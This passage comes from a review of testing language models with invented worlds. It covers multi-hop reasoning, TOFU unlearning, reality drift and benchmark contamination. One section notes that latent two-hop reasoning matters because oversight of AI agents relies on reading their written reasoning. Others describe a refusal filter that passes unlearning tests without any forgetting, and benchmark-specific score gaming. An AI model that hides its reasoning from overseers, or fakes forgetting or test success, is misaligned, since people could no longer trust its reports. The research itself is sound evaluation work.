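| Ten documents, including all the right ones | None, or in favour of the invented names |

One possible reason a search widens the gap is that the question about Derek Veylan doesn't mention Metronis, so a single search may find Veylan's page and miss the city's. With real names, the model can fill in the missing information from memory. A model that can search again after reading Veylan's page can look up Metronis, which is probably why alternating between searching and reasoning helps. Gu and colleagues also found that the searches retrieved fewer of the needed documents in the invented world. Their retrieval system uses GPT-5-mini to index the documents, so it too may work better with familiar names.

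A low score in an invented world could mean that the questions are hard or that the system lacks background knowledge, and the gap between its real and invented scores helps to tell which. Suppose a system that searches once scores 40 F1 on the invented version. If it scores 42 on the real version, the questions are probably just hard, or the system is bad at searching. If it scores 65, the missing background knowledge accounts for the 25-point difference. Even then, the tester doesn't know whether that knowledge helps the system find documents or lets it skip the reasoning. Supplying the right documents helps to settle this, because a model that then does equally well in both worlds can evidently do the reasoning without the familiar names.

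Prior knowledge still helps when a model has to find information itself. In another task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. When they saw only the links, the gap between the real-name and fictional versions was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and the Kimi K2 models, and about 20 for the others. Showing them the text of each page narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but didn't close it. In 35% of its steps in the real-name version, GPT-5-mini still mentioned something it had not read on any page. One model, for example, used prior knowledge that Ghent is in Belgium to choose a link to Ghent.

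Which score is more useful depends on what the model will be used for. A company that wants a model to search its internal files should look mainly at the invented-name score, since the model won't know the people and projects in those files. The real-name score better predicts how the model will do on well-known subjects.

Practice in fictional worlds also seems to improve reasoning about real ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on puzzles and fictional worlds, including Gong and colleagues' PhantomWiki. The models then did better on several real multi-hop question sets, including Gu and colleagues' real-name questions. Rewarding the models only for using the right answer format did not bring this improvement. But the real questions come from Wikipedia, which the models had probably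 been trained on, so the reinforcement learning may partly have taught them to make better use of facts they had already learned. Testing the same models on the matching invented-name questions would help to separate this effect from better reasoning.

Parallel worlds are less useful for fine-tuning tests, because a model already knows much of the real-name version before the training starts.

### Combining two facts without written reasoning

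Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the clearest sign that fine-tuning models on invented facts can produce misleading results. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts about 693 invented couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

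For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. They learned these facts almost perfectly, and they usually answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct city was no more likely than a city from another couple's answer.

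The models may fail because of which layers they store the facts in. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, so it has to look up the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones, and the models still failed.

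They succeeded in other conditions, however. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Facts to combine | Where the model got them | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts | Separate training documents | Chance |
| Two invented facts | The same training document | Above chance |
| Two invented facts | The prompt | Above chance |
| One invented and one real fact | Fine-tuning and pretraining | About 20% |

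In the mixed condition, for example, the model learned that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. It then had to name the creator of that language, which it could know only from pretraining. When questions like this named the real thing directly, as in "Who created Scala?", the model answered about 65% correctly, so the 20% is nearly a third of what it could have achieved.

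The two experiments differ in the number of facts as well as their origin. The mixed experiment taught only about 20 facts at a time, compared with almost 1,400 about the couples. Balesni and colleagues ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the rewording as explanations, but not the number of facts.

The distinction matters for AI safety because many plans for overseeing AI agents rely on reading their written reasoning. If models couldn't combine even two facts without writing out their reasoning, they would have to write down most of any complicated plan, where overseers could read it. Someone who had tested only pairs of invented facts might have wrongly concluded that models have this limit. Balesni and colleagues call such misleading results "spurious failures".

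Newer models are much better than older ones at combining real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of them correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 60% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the question, and 46% when it didn't. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned in a way Greenblatt couldn't see.

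### Is it the invention or the training?

Models usually learn real facts in pretraining and invented ones in fine-tuning, so a difference in results could be due to the training stage or to the facts being invented. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on random symbols, which made all its facts equally artificial. The training data included every fact separately, but only some of the facts appeared in questions that combined them.

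The model learned to answer a new combined question if the fact needed for the last step had already been the last step of a question in training. Otherwise it always failed, however long the training lasted. When a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, as a combined question requires.

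This would explain Balesni and colleagues' results. Their models had seen Hay's birthplace only as a separate fact, whereas Scala's creator probably appears in the pretraining data in many contexts that require more than one step. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar pattern with ordinary sentences. Their models had 97% accuracy on the separate facts but could answer new combined questions only about individuals who had appeared in such combinations during pretraining.

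The failure also occurs with real people. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked about something that follows from the change, such as that person's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30% of these questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts correctly.

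According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches a model to say "Japan" but not to treat the phrase "her country" as a reference to Japan while it works out the answer. Shi therefore added a term to the training loss. It makes the model's internal activity at the end of a phrase like "her country" resemble its activity when it reads about Japan. The loss is

‖h − e‖²/‖e‖²,

where h is the list of numbers the model computes for the phrase and e the list the original model computes for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On Balesni and colleagues' mixed questions, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%, with 67% as the most it could have achieved.

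Much of the original failure was therefore due to the training method, not to a limit on what the model could do. Shi's method may work less well for pairs of invented facts, which the main experiments don't include. Before this training, the model has seen a lot of text about Japan but none about Hay, so it has no useful internal activity about Hay for the training to copy.

Testers can therefore expect results from fine-tuning tests to carry over best to real facts that a model also learns through fine-tuning, such as a company's new product range. The results are much weaker evidence about facts learned in pretraining. Testers should let the model reason in writing on questions that need two of the invented facts, unless the test is about silent reasoning. Park and colleagues' question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is closer to the mixed condition, because the model can already add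 and multiply.

### Forgetting invented authors

Invented facts are also useful for testing unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A developer might do this when a person asks for private information to be removed. The ideal test compares the changed model with one that never saw the information, but if the information is about a real person, building that second model would require finding every document that mentions that person and repeating pretraining without those documents.

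This comparison takes little compute when the people are invented. Maini and colleagues fine-tune a model on all of TOFU's questions and answers, then apply an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 invented authors. They also fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors. Apart from coincidences such as the shared book title, this reference model's training data contains nothing about the forgotten authors.

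They measure what a model still knows with the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five similar but false answers. If the correct answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false one says romance. The ratio is

R = (average of P(w)^(1/|w|) over the false answers w)/P(c)^(1/|c|),

where c is the paraphrased correct answer, P is the probability the model gives to an answer and |w| and |c| are the lengths in tokens. The exponents keep long answers from being at a disadvantage. If the correct answer gets 0.6 and the false ones average 0.3, R is 0.5. A model that knows nothing about Montenegro has less reason to prefer the correct answer, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1.

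The next step is to compare the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model on all questions about the forgotten authors. Let F(x) and G(x) be the shares of questions on which the two models have a ratio of at most x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest difference between them,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

and calculates how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test can't tell the two models apart, which isn't proof that they are the same. With 2 authors there are only 40 questions, and by the usual approximation a model passes the 0.05 threshold as long as D is below about 0.30. With 20 authors, D has to be below about 0.10.

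None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 worked well. With 2 authors to forget, none reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but became useless. One answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running". Newer methods score far better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for 2 authors, and a survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), describes a method that meets the criterion with little damage to other knowledge. Researchers still use TOFU. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), Belieni, Erthal and colleagues test their method on it and on a set about real people.

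### What a good TOFU score can hide

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks like TOFU are weak measures of progress. They put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten, and one about Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember. The reference model made something up about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused both. Another method, which uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten authors, let both through, and the model named Abilov.

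Thaker and colleagues also wrote a filter that replaces any answer with a refusal if the question or answer contains the full name of an author the model is meant to forget. It blocked every question about these authors when there were 2 or 10 of them and 99.7% when there were 20, and it never blocked a question about the other authors. It did this without making the underlying model forget anything. The filter doesn't defeat the forget quality metric, because the truth ratio is undefined if every answer has zero probability, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed refusal doesn't match the reference model. But it shows how easy it is to recognise from the questions what to forget. Real people are harder to filter, since documents also refer to them by surname, job or family relationship.

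*K-Bench* (2026) finds that forget quality has a weakness too, because a model that merely refuses to answer can score highly even if other kinds of prompt still bring out the information. This is plausible because a model that has learned to refuse may give the true and false answers similarly low probabilities, making their ratio similar to that of a model that never knew the answer.

The reference model allows stricter comparisons than this one ratio. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) measured the probabilities that other models assigned to answers written by a reference model. Reference models from separate training runs assigned similar probabilities, but unlearned models assigned much lower ones, even though most unlearning methods had improved forget quality.

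*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that the way GPT-4 wrote the set also created spurious correlations between the authors to forget and those to remember. As a result, training on the remembered authors can bring back knowledge of the forgotten ones, and successful forgetting can damage what the model should keep.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit for comparing unlearning methods, fixes some of the problems. TOFU tests models on the questions they were trained on, so the toolkit adds paraphrased questions. These make it harder for a model to pass by suppressing its answer to one wording, but they don't test whether it can handle a prompt that includes both a forgotten author and a remembered one. The toolkit also tests whether an attacker could tell that the model once trained on the forgotten data.

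### Are recently learned facts easier to remove?

Even a perfect TOFU score wouldn't show whether an unlearning method works on facts from pretraining. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested five methods on Llama 2 7B, using real celebrities learned in pretraining and invented people learned in fine-tuning. The knowledge from fine-tuning was more fragile. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found the same in models that also process images. It compared real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and in both cases the fine-tuned knowledge was lost much faster.

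A likely reason is that an unlearning method can largely reverse a recent, narrow change to the weights, whereas knowledge from pretraining has many more connections to other things the model knows. A method that succeeds on TOFU may therefore fail on a real person or damage related knowledge. For this reason, *PULSE* (2025), another benchmark for models that process images, tests the two kinds of knowledge separately.

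But the real and invented subjects in these comparisons also differ in when the model learned about them, because the real ones all come from pretraining and the invented ones all from fine-tuning. They differ in fame too. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to imitate a private individual with a single Wikipedia article, not a celebrity who appears in thousands of documents, so a fairer test would compare invented authors with obscure real ones. To find out whether invention itself matters, researchers could also fine-tune a model on real facts it doesn't know and see whether those are as easy to remove as invented ones.

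### Does the model treat the documents as fiction or as fact?

People can remember that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he existed. If a model similarly kept invented facts apart from real ones, it might use them differently. Evidence from Nutter and colleagues suggests that models don't reliably make this separation when the invented facts appear in documents written as factual.

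They trained models on reports, company messages and news articles about invented organisations and products, then repeated their real-or-fictional test. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents. For the last column, they trained the model's pretrained version instead and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, a method they call grafting.

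| | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the entities in the documents are real | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between real entities and other made-up ones | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Probability that the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* is real | 3% | 53% | 18% |

The model came to rate the invented entities as real, but it also became much worse at telling other fiction from reality. Nutter and colleagues call this second effect reality drift. Grafting produced the same belief with much less drift, so the drift must depend partly on how the model is trained, not just on what the documents contain.

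Based on the model's internal activity, however, the estimated probability that unrelated made-up entities are real rose only from 45% to 50%, while the estimate for real entities fell from 76% to 60%. The training may therefore have blurred the model's distinction between real and made-up entities more than it created new beliefs.

A model's statement that a company is real is also weak evidence of belief, since the model may only have learned how the documents describe the company. A stronger test would check whether the model relies on the company's existence in an unrelated task, for instance by recommending its products to someone who never mentioned it.

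How the facts are presented may also matter. Balesni and colleagues' prompts described Russ and Hay as fictional characters from a saga, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted documents that could pass for web pages. A model might well treat the couples as fictional and Lake Ypsilon as a real place, and nobody seems to have tested whether this changes how it uses the facts.

Labelling the documents can limit the drift. When Nutter and colleagues put a special marker at the start of every training document, the average probability assigned to unrelated made-up entities being real after ordinary fine-tuning fell from 59% to 28%. The marker also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. A general-knowledge quiz like TriviaQA may not reveal the drift, because a model can still know who wrote *Harry Potter* while becoming less sure that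 Harry is fictional. A more direct check is to ask the model, before and after training, whether a few famous characters are real.

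## How long does a published set stay uncontaminated?

A fictional set is certain to be clean only for models that finished training before its text left the makers' computers. That can happen well before publication. Monteiro and colleagues released the first part of *REPLIQA* in June 2024, but they had begun sending it to model providers in late May, and ten of its documents had gone to online services in January. There is no fixed safe period for models trained later, because contamination depends on what each developer collects and filters out.

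### How an invented fact enters training data

The published dataset is itself the most direct source of contamination. A web crawler collecting training data copies a public file about Lake Ypsilon like any other page.

Published question sets about real subjects have ended up in pretraining data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models on 20 well-known benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's whole question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. None of the 20 benchmarks is about a fictional world, but a crawler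 would collect invented text in the same way.

Blocking the dataset's own page doesn't stop copies. *Gaperon* (2025) traced many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations, to an educational website whose content was in a web corpus used to pretrain OLMo 2. Papers and code also spread a set's contents. Glockner and colleagues print the question about Selvia Renek's article in their paper, with the two sentences that answer it. Eliav published the models' raw outputs along with the program that generates the Book of Veyra, so the book's facts are also online in the models' answers.

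Testing a closed model means sending its provider the questions and, in an informed test, the documents too. For this reason, Monteiro and colleagues treat the first part of REPLIQA as potentially leaked. GPT-4o generated the text of NEOQA, so that text was on a provider's servers from the start. A provider may promise not to train on such material, but outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise.

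Someone may also turn the documents into new training data, such as summaries or questions and answers. This text can contain the invented facts without sharing a sentence with the original, which makes it hard to filter out. Some researchers train on the set directly. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on one part of *REPLIQA* to extract answers from documents. Monteiro and colleagues ask people not to train on *REPLIQA*, but its licence allows it.

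A model with web access can find the published answers during the test, even if it never trained on them. Fiction published online can easily reach a chatbot's answers. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called bixonimania in 2024 and uploaded two fake studies about it, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots then described the condition as real. They could have learned of it in training or found it through a search, and their answers alone don't show which.

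### Has a later model recalled a fictional set?

Nobody seems to have documented a published fictional-world set becoming contaminated. The closest case involves PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles built from made-up statements such as "Each sheep is a feline." *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) had small models translate the puzzles into code for a logic solver, then replaced the concepts and names with new ones. Falcon3 10B's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B stayed above 99%.

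The paper takes Falcon's drop as a sign of contamination. But each puzzle supplies its own statements, so remembering facts from older puzzles would not help much. Falcon may simply make more mistakes with less familiar words.

The lack of documented contamination is weak evidence that fictional sets have stayed clean, because few people seem to have looked for it. One way to check is to repeat an old test on new models. In 2024, Monteiro and colleagues asked six models the answerable questions in the first part of *REPLIQA* without showing them the documents, and the models scored between 10 and 16 F1. If a new model scored 40 on the same test, leakage would be the most likely explanation.

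Randomly chosen facts make contamination easier to detect. Eliav puts the chance of guessing a person's name in the Book of Veyra at about 1 in 1,000. A model without the documents would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting three of 200 such questions right by luck.

The continuation test from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would also work on a fictional set, but it can give false alarms. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a set built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model that has one sentence of a pair can easily produce the other. Worlds written from templates can cause the same false alarms, so a match should count only if it includes a fact that the template doesn't determine.

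Leakage would undermine TOFU's reference model as well as its scores. That model is supposed never to have been trained on text about the forgotten authors. If the pretraining data already include TOFU, a model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors has still been trained on text about the forgotten ones.

### What the protections prevent

| Protection | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost |
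|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Training on a part before its release | Anything after the release | The makers need several sets, and users must wait |
| Encryption | Crawlers collecting readable text | Decrypted copies, quotations and questions sent to providers | Users must decrypt the files |
| No-derivatives licence | Lawful sharing of altered versions | Exact copies and people who ignore the licence | Others can't share a corrected version |
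| Canary string | Accidental training, if developers filter for it | Excerpts without the string | Almost nothing |
| Private test set | Collection from the public web | Questions sent to providers and leaks by insiders | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Fresh world | Recall of the old facts | Practice on similar worlds | Testers must show that it is equally hard |

Monteiro and colleagues divided *REPLIQA* into five parts of about 3,590 documents each, with the same mix of topics. They released the first in June 2024 and scheduled the second for that December and the other three at two-month intervals through June 2025. *Highlight & Summarize* described the release as complete by August 2025, so all five parts are now public.

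Apart from ten documents, the division was random, so a model that has seen none of the parts should do about equally well on each. Monteiro and colleagues therefore define a leakage gap,

G = S₀ − Sₗ,

where S₀ is the score on the first part and Sₗ the score on the latest one. With almost 18,000 questions in each part, the gap can be quite precise. For a model that scores 60%, its 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points, if results on questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.1.

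Nobody seems to have published this gap, or even the scores for each part, so it is unclear whether the scores differ. The gap is also much less useful now that every part is public. A model trained in 2026 may have learned from all five parts equally, in which case G would be near zero even though every score was inflated. A blind test is more informative for such a model.

Glockner and colleagues encrypted NEOQA, so a crawler that copies the files gets scrambled text, while a user with the key can restore the original. Encryption doesn't protect the examples in their paper or the text that users send to model providers, so their description of the set as free from the risk of contamination for future models is too strong. The licence forbids people to share altered versions, but it doesn't make clear whether a model trained on the text legally counts as one.

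A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a question set put in every file. Developers can discard any page that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. If a model can, it must have trained on a page with the code, though perhaps not on one with the answers. The check can't detect training on excerpts that left the code out.

A tester with a generator can replace the world after a leak, but has to keep the new seed secret until the test is over. Eliav's program builds names from a fixed stock of syllables, so a name from the old world could recur in the new one with different facts. A model that remembered the old world might then give an outdated answer. The tester can prevent this by removing repeated names.

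### Is the fresh world equally hard?

If a model scores 80% on the old world and 72% on a new one, the old world may have leaked into the training data, or the new one may be harder. Glockner and colleagues note that frequent updates make it difficult to track progress consistently.

In one test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on 89 coding tasks fell from 75.8% to 62.5% when the requirements or starting code were changed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models had overfitted to the original versions. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the test had no control model known to have finished training before the originals were published.

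Dividing a set at random, as in *REPLIQA*, avoids the problem if the makers prepare all the parts in advance. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. For a single model that passes half the tasks, this difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. An easier public half could also raise all the gaps, but it would not by itself explain why they averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source models. *MCP-Atlas* sensibly treats the gaps as a reason for closer inspection, not as evidence of contamination.

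For a world generated later, the tester can start by matching the number of reasoning steps, the length of the documents and the types of answer. The next step is to run both worlds on a control model that finished training before the first one left its makers' hands. If A is the score of the model under test and C that of the control, the estimated effect of leakage is

L = (A_old − A_new) − (C_old − C_new).

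Suppose the model under test drops from 80% to 72% and the control drops from 61% to 58%. The fresh world then seems to be about 3 points harder, which leaves an estimated leakage, L, of 5 points. Suppose also that each world has 100 events, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the two models' errors on the same world have a correlation of 0.5. The margin of error on L is then about 5 points, so even this result is borderline and could be chance. With four times as many events, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

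The calculation also assumes that extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same amount. The score of a weak control that was mostly guessing would hardly drop, so it is better to use several controls, including some that score close to the model under test.

### New facts, old habits

Rerunning the same prompts through the same language model gives new names and events, but the same patterns recur, such as comparing time to a river or putting "echoes" in book titles. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports that documents written entirely by language models tended to be logically simple and very similar to one another.

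When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama on about two thirds of their events, its score rose by 13.4 points on those events and by 12.9 points on the held-out ones. If the first group had been a leaked world and the second its replacement, switching to the replacement would have removed only half a point of the gain. L would be about 0.5, and a tester might conclude that the leak had hardly affected the score.

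Having a different model write the new world should reduce this effect, though different models share some habits. Letting a program choose the facts at random is safer.

### Training on the kind of task

A developer can also raise scores on a fictional set without using any of its facts, by training on similar examples or tuning the model to the set's format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test items themselves are in the training data. Testing the model on a new fictional world can expose leaked facts but not benchmaxxing, because a model that has practised the kind of task will do just as well on the new world.

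*Learning to Learn from Context* shows how large the effect of such training can be. The AllSpark team collected 3,515 public documents, had a model change their names and numbers, and produced 9,625 questions that passed the gap check. A larger teacher model answered the questions, and the student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the student for the share of criteria it met.

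| Test | Before training | GLM-5.2 as teacher | Qwen3.8-2.4T as teacher | Qwen3.8-2.4T, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench, all tasks | 13.7 | 19.8 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| CL-bench, fictional or unclear contexts | 17.5 | Not reported | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| CL-bench, public or modified documents | 9.0 | Not reported | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| AALCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
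| IFBench (following instructions) | 57.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| AdvancedIF (following instructions) | 59.6 | 50.6 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 47.4 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 20.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

Leaked facts probably didn't cause the rise from 17.5% to 32.9%. The team doesn't report checking its documents for overlap with CL-bench's, but any overlap should mainly affect the public documents, where the student improved far less.

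The team concludes that the student learned a general way of reasoning that carries over to fictional contexts. With Qwen3.8-2.4T as teacher, the student also improved at reading long documents, following instructions and solving puzzles, which supports this conclusion. Its factual knowledge did not improve, which is what one would expect from training that teaches a model to use documents.

But the training also closely resembled CL-bench. It covered 16 of the benchmark's 18 subcategories, and each question came with a system prompt and a list of criteria, such as content, format and persona. The reward stage copied CL-bench's judge prompt word for word. The student may therefore have learned what scores well under this kind of grading.

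The student taught by GLM-5.2 is the best evidence for this reading. It gained 6.1 points on CL-bench but barely improved on AALCR and got worse on all five tests of instruction following, including a 9-point drop on AdvancedIF. A model evidently doesn't have to get better at following instructions in general to gain a lot on CL-bench. After the team trained this student further with rewards, its score rose from 19.8% to 24.5% on CL-bench but fell from 10.4% to 9.1% on *CL-bench Life*.

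Rewards also made the Qwen-taught student's answers longer, raising the median from 1,492 tokens to 2,569. Longer answers can meet more criteria, but the student more often broke the criteria against making things up. In this stage it gained 1.8 points on CL-bench, which is small enough to be due to chance, and lost 12 points on ARC-AGI-1.

Longer reasoning may be another source of the broad gains, since it could help with puzzles and mathematics as well as documents. The Qwen-taught student's median reasoning grew from about 3,000 tokens to 7,600, close to its teacher's 7,850. But longer reasoning can't explain all the gains, because the GLM-taught student reasoned no longer than before and still improved on CL-bench.

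Both readings are probably partly right. The Qwen-taught student improved on too many different tests for adaptation to CL-bench to fully explain its gains, but the GLM-taught student's results show that adaptation could explain a substantial part of the gain on the fictional contexts. To separate the two explanations, the team could train another student on the same teacher's answers to document questions without personas or lists of criteria, then test both students on a fictional set with a different format, such as NEOQA. If the original student were ahead only on CL-bench, its extra gain would probably come from adaptation to the test's style.
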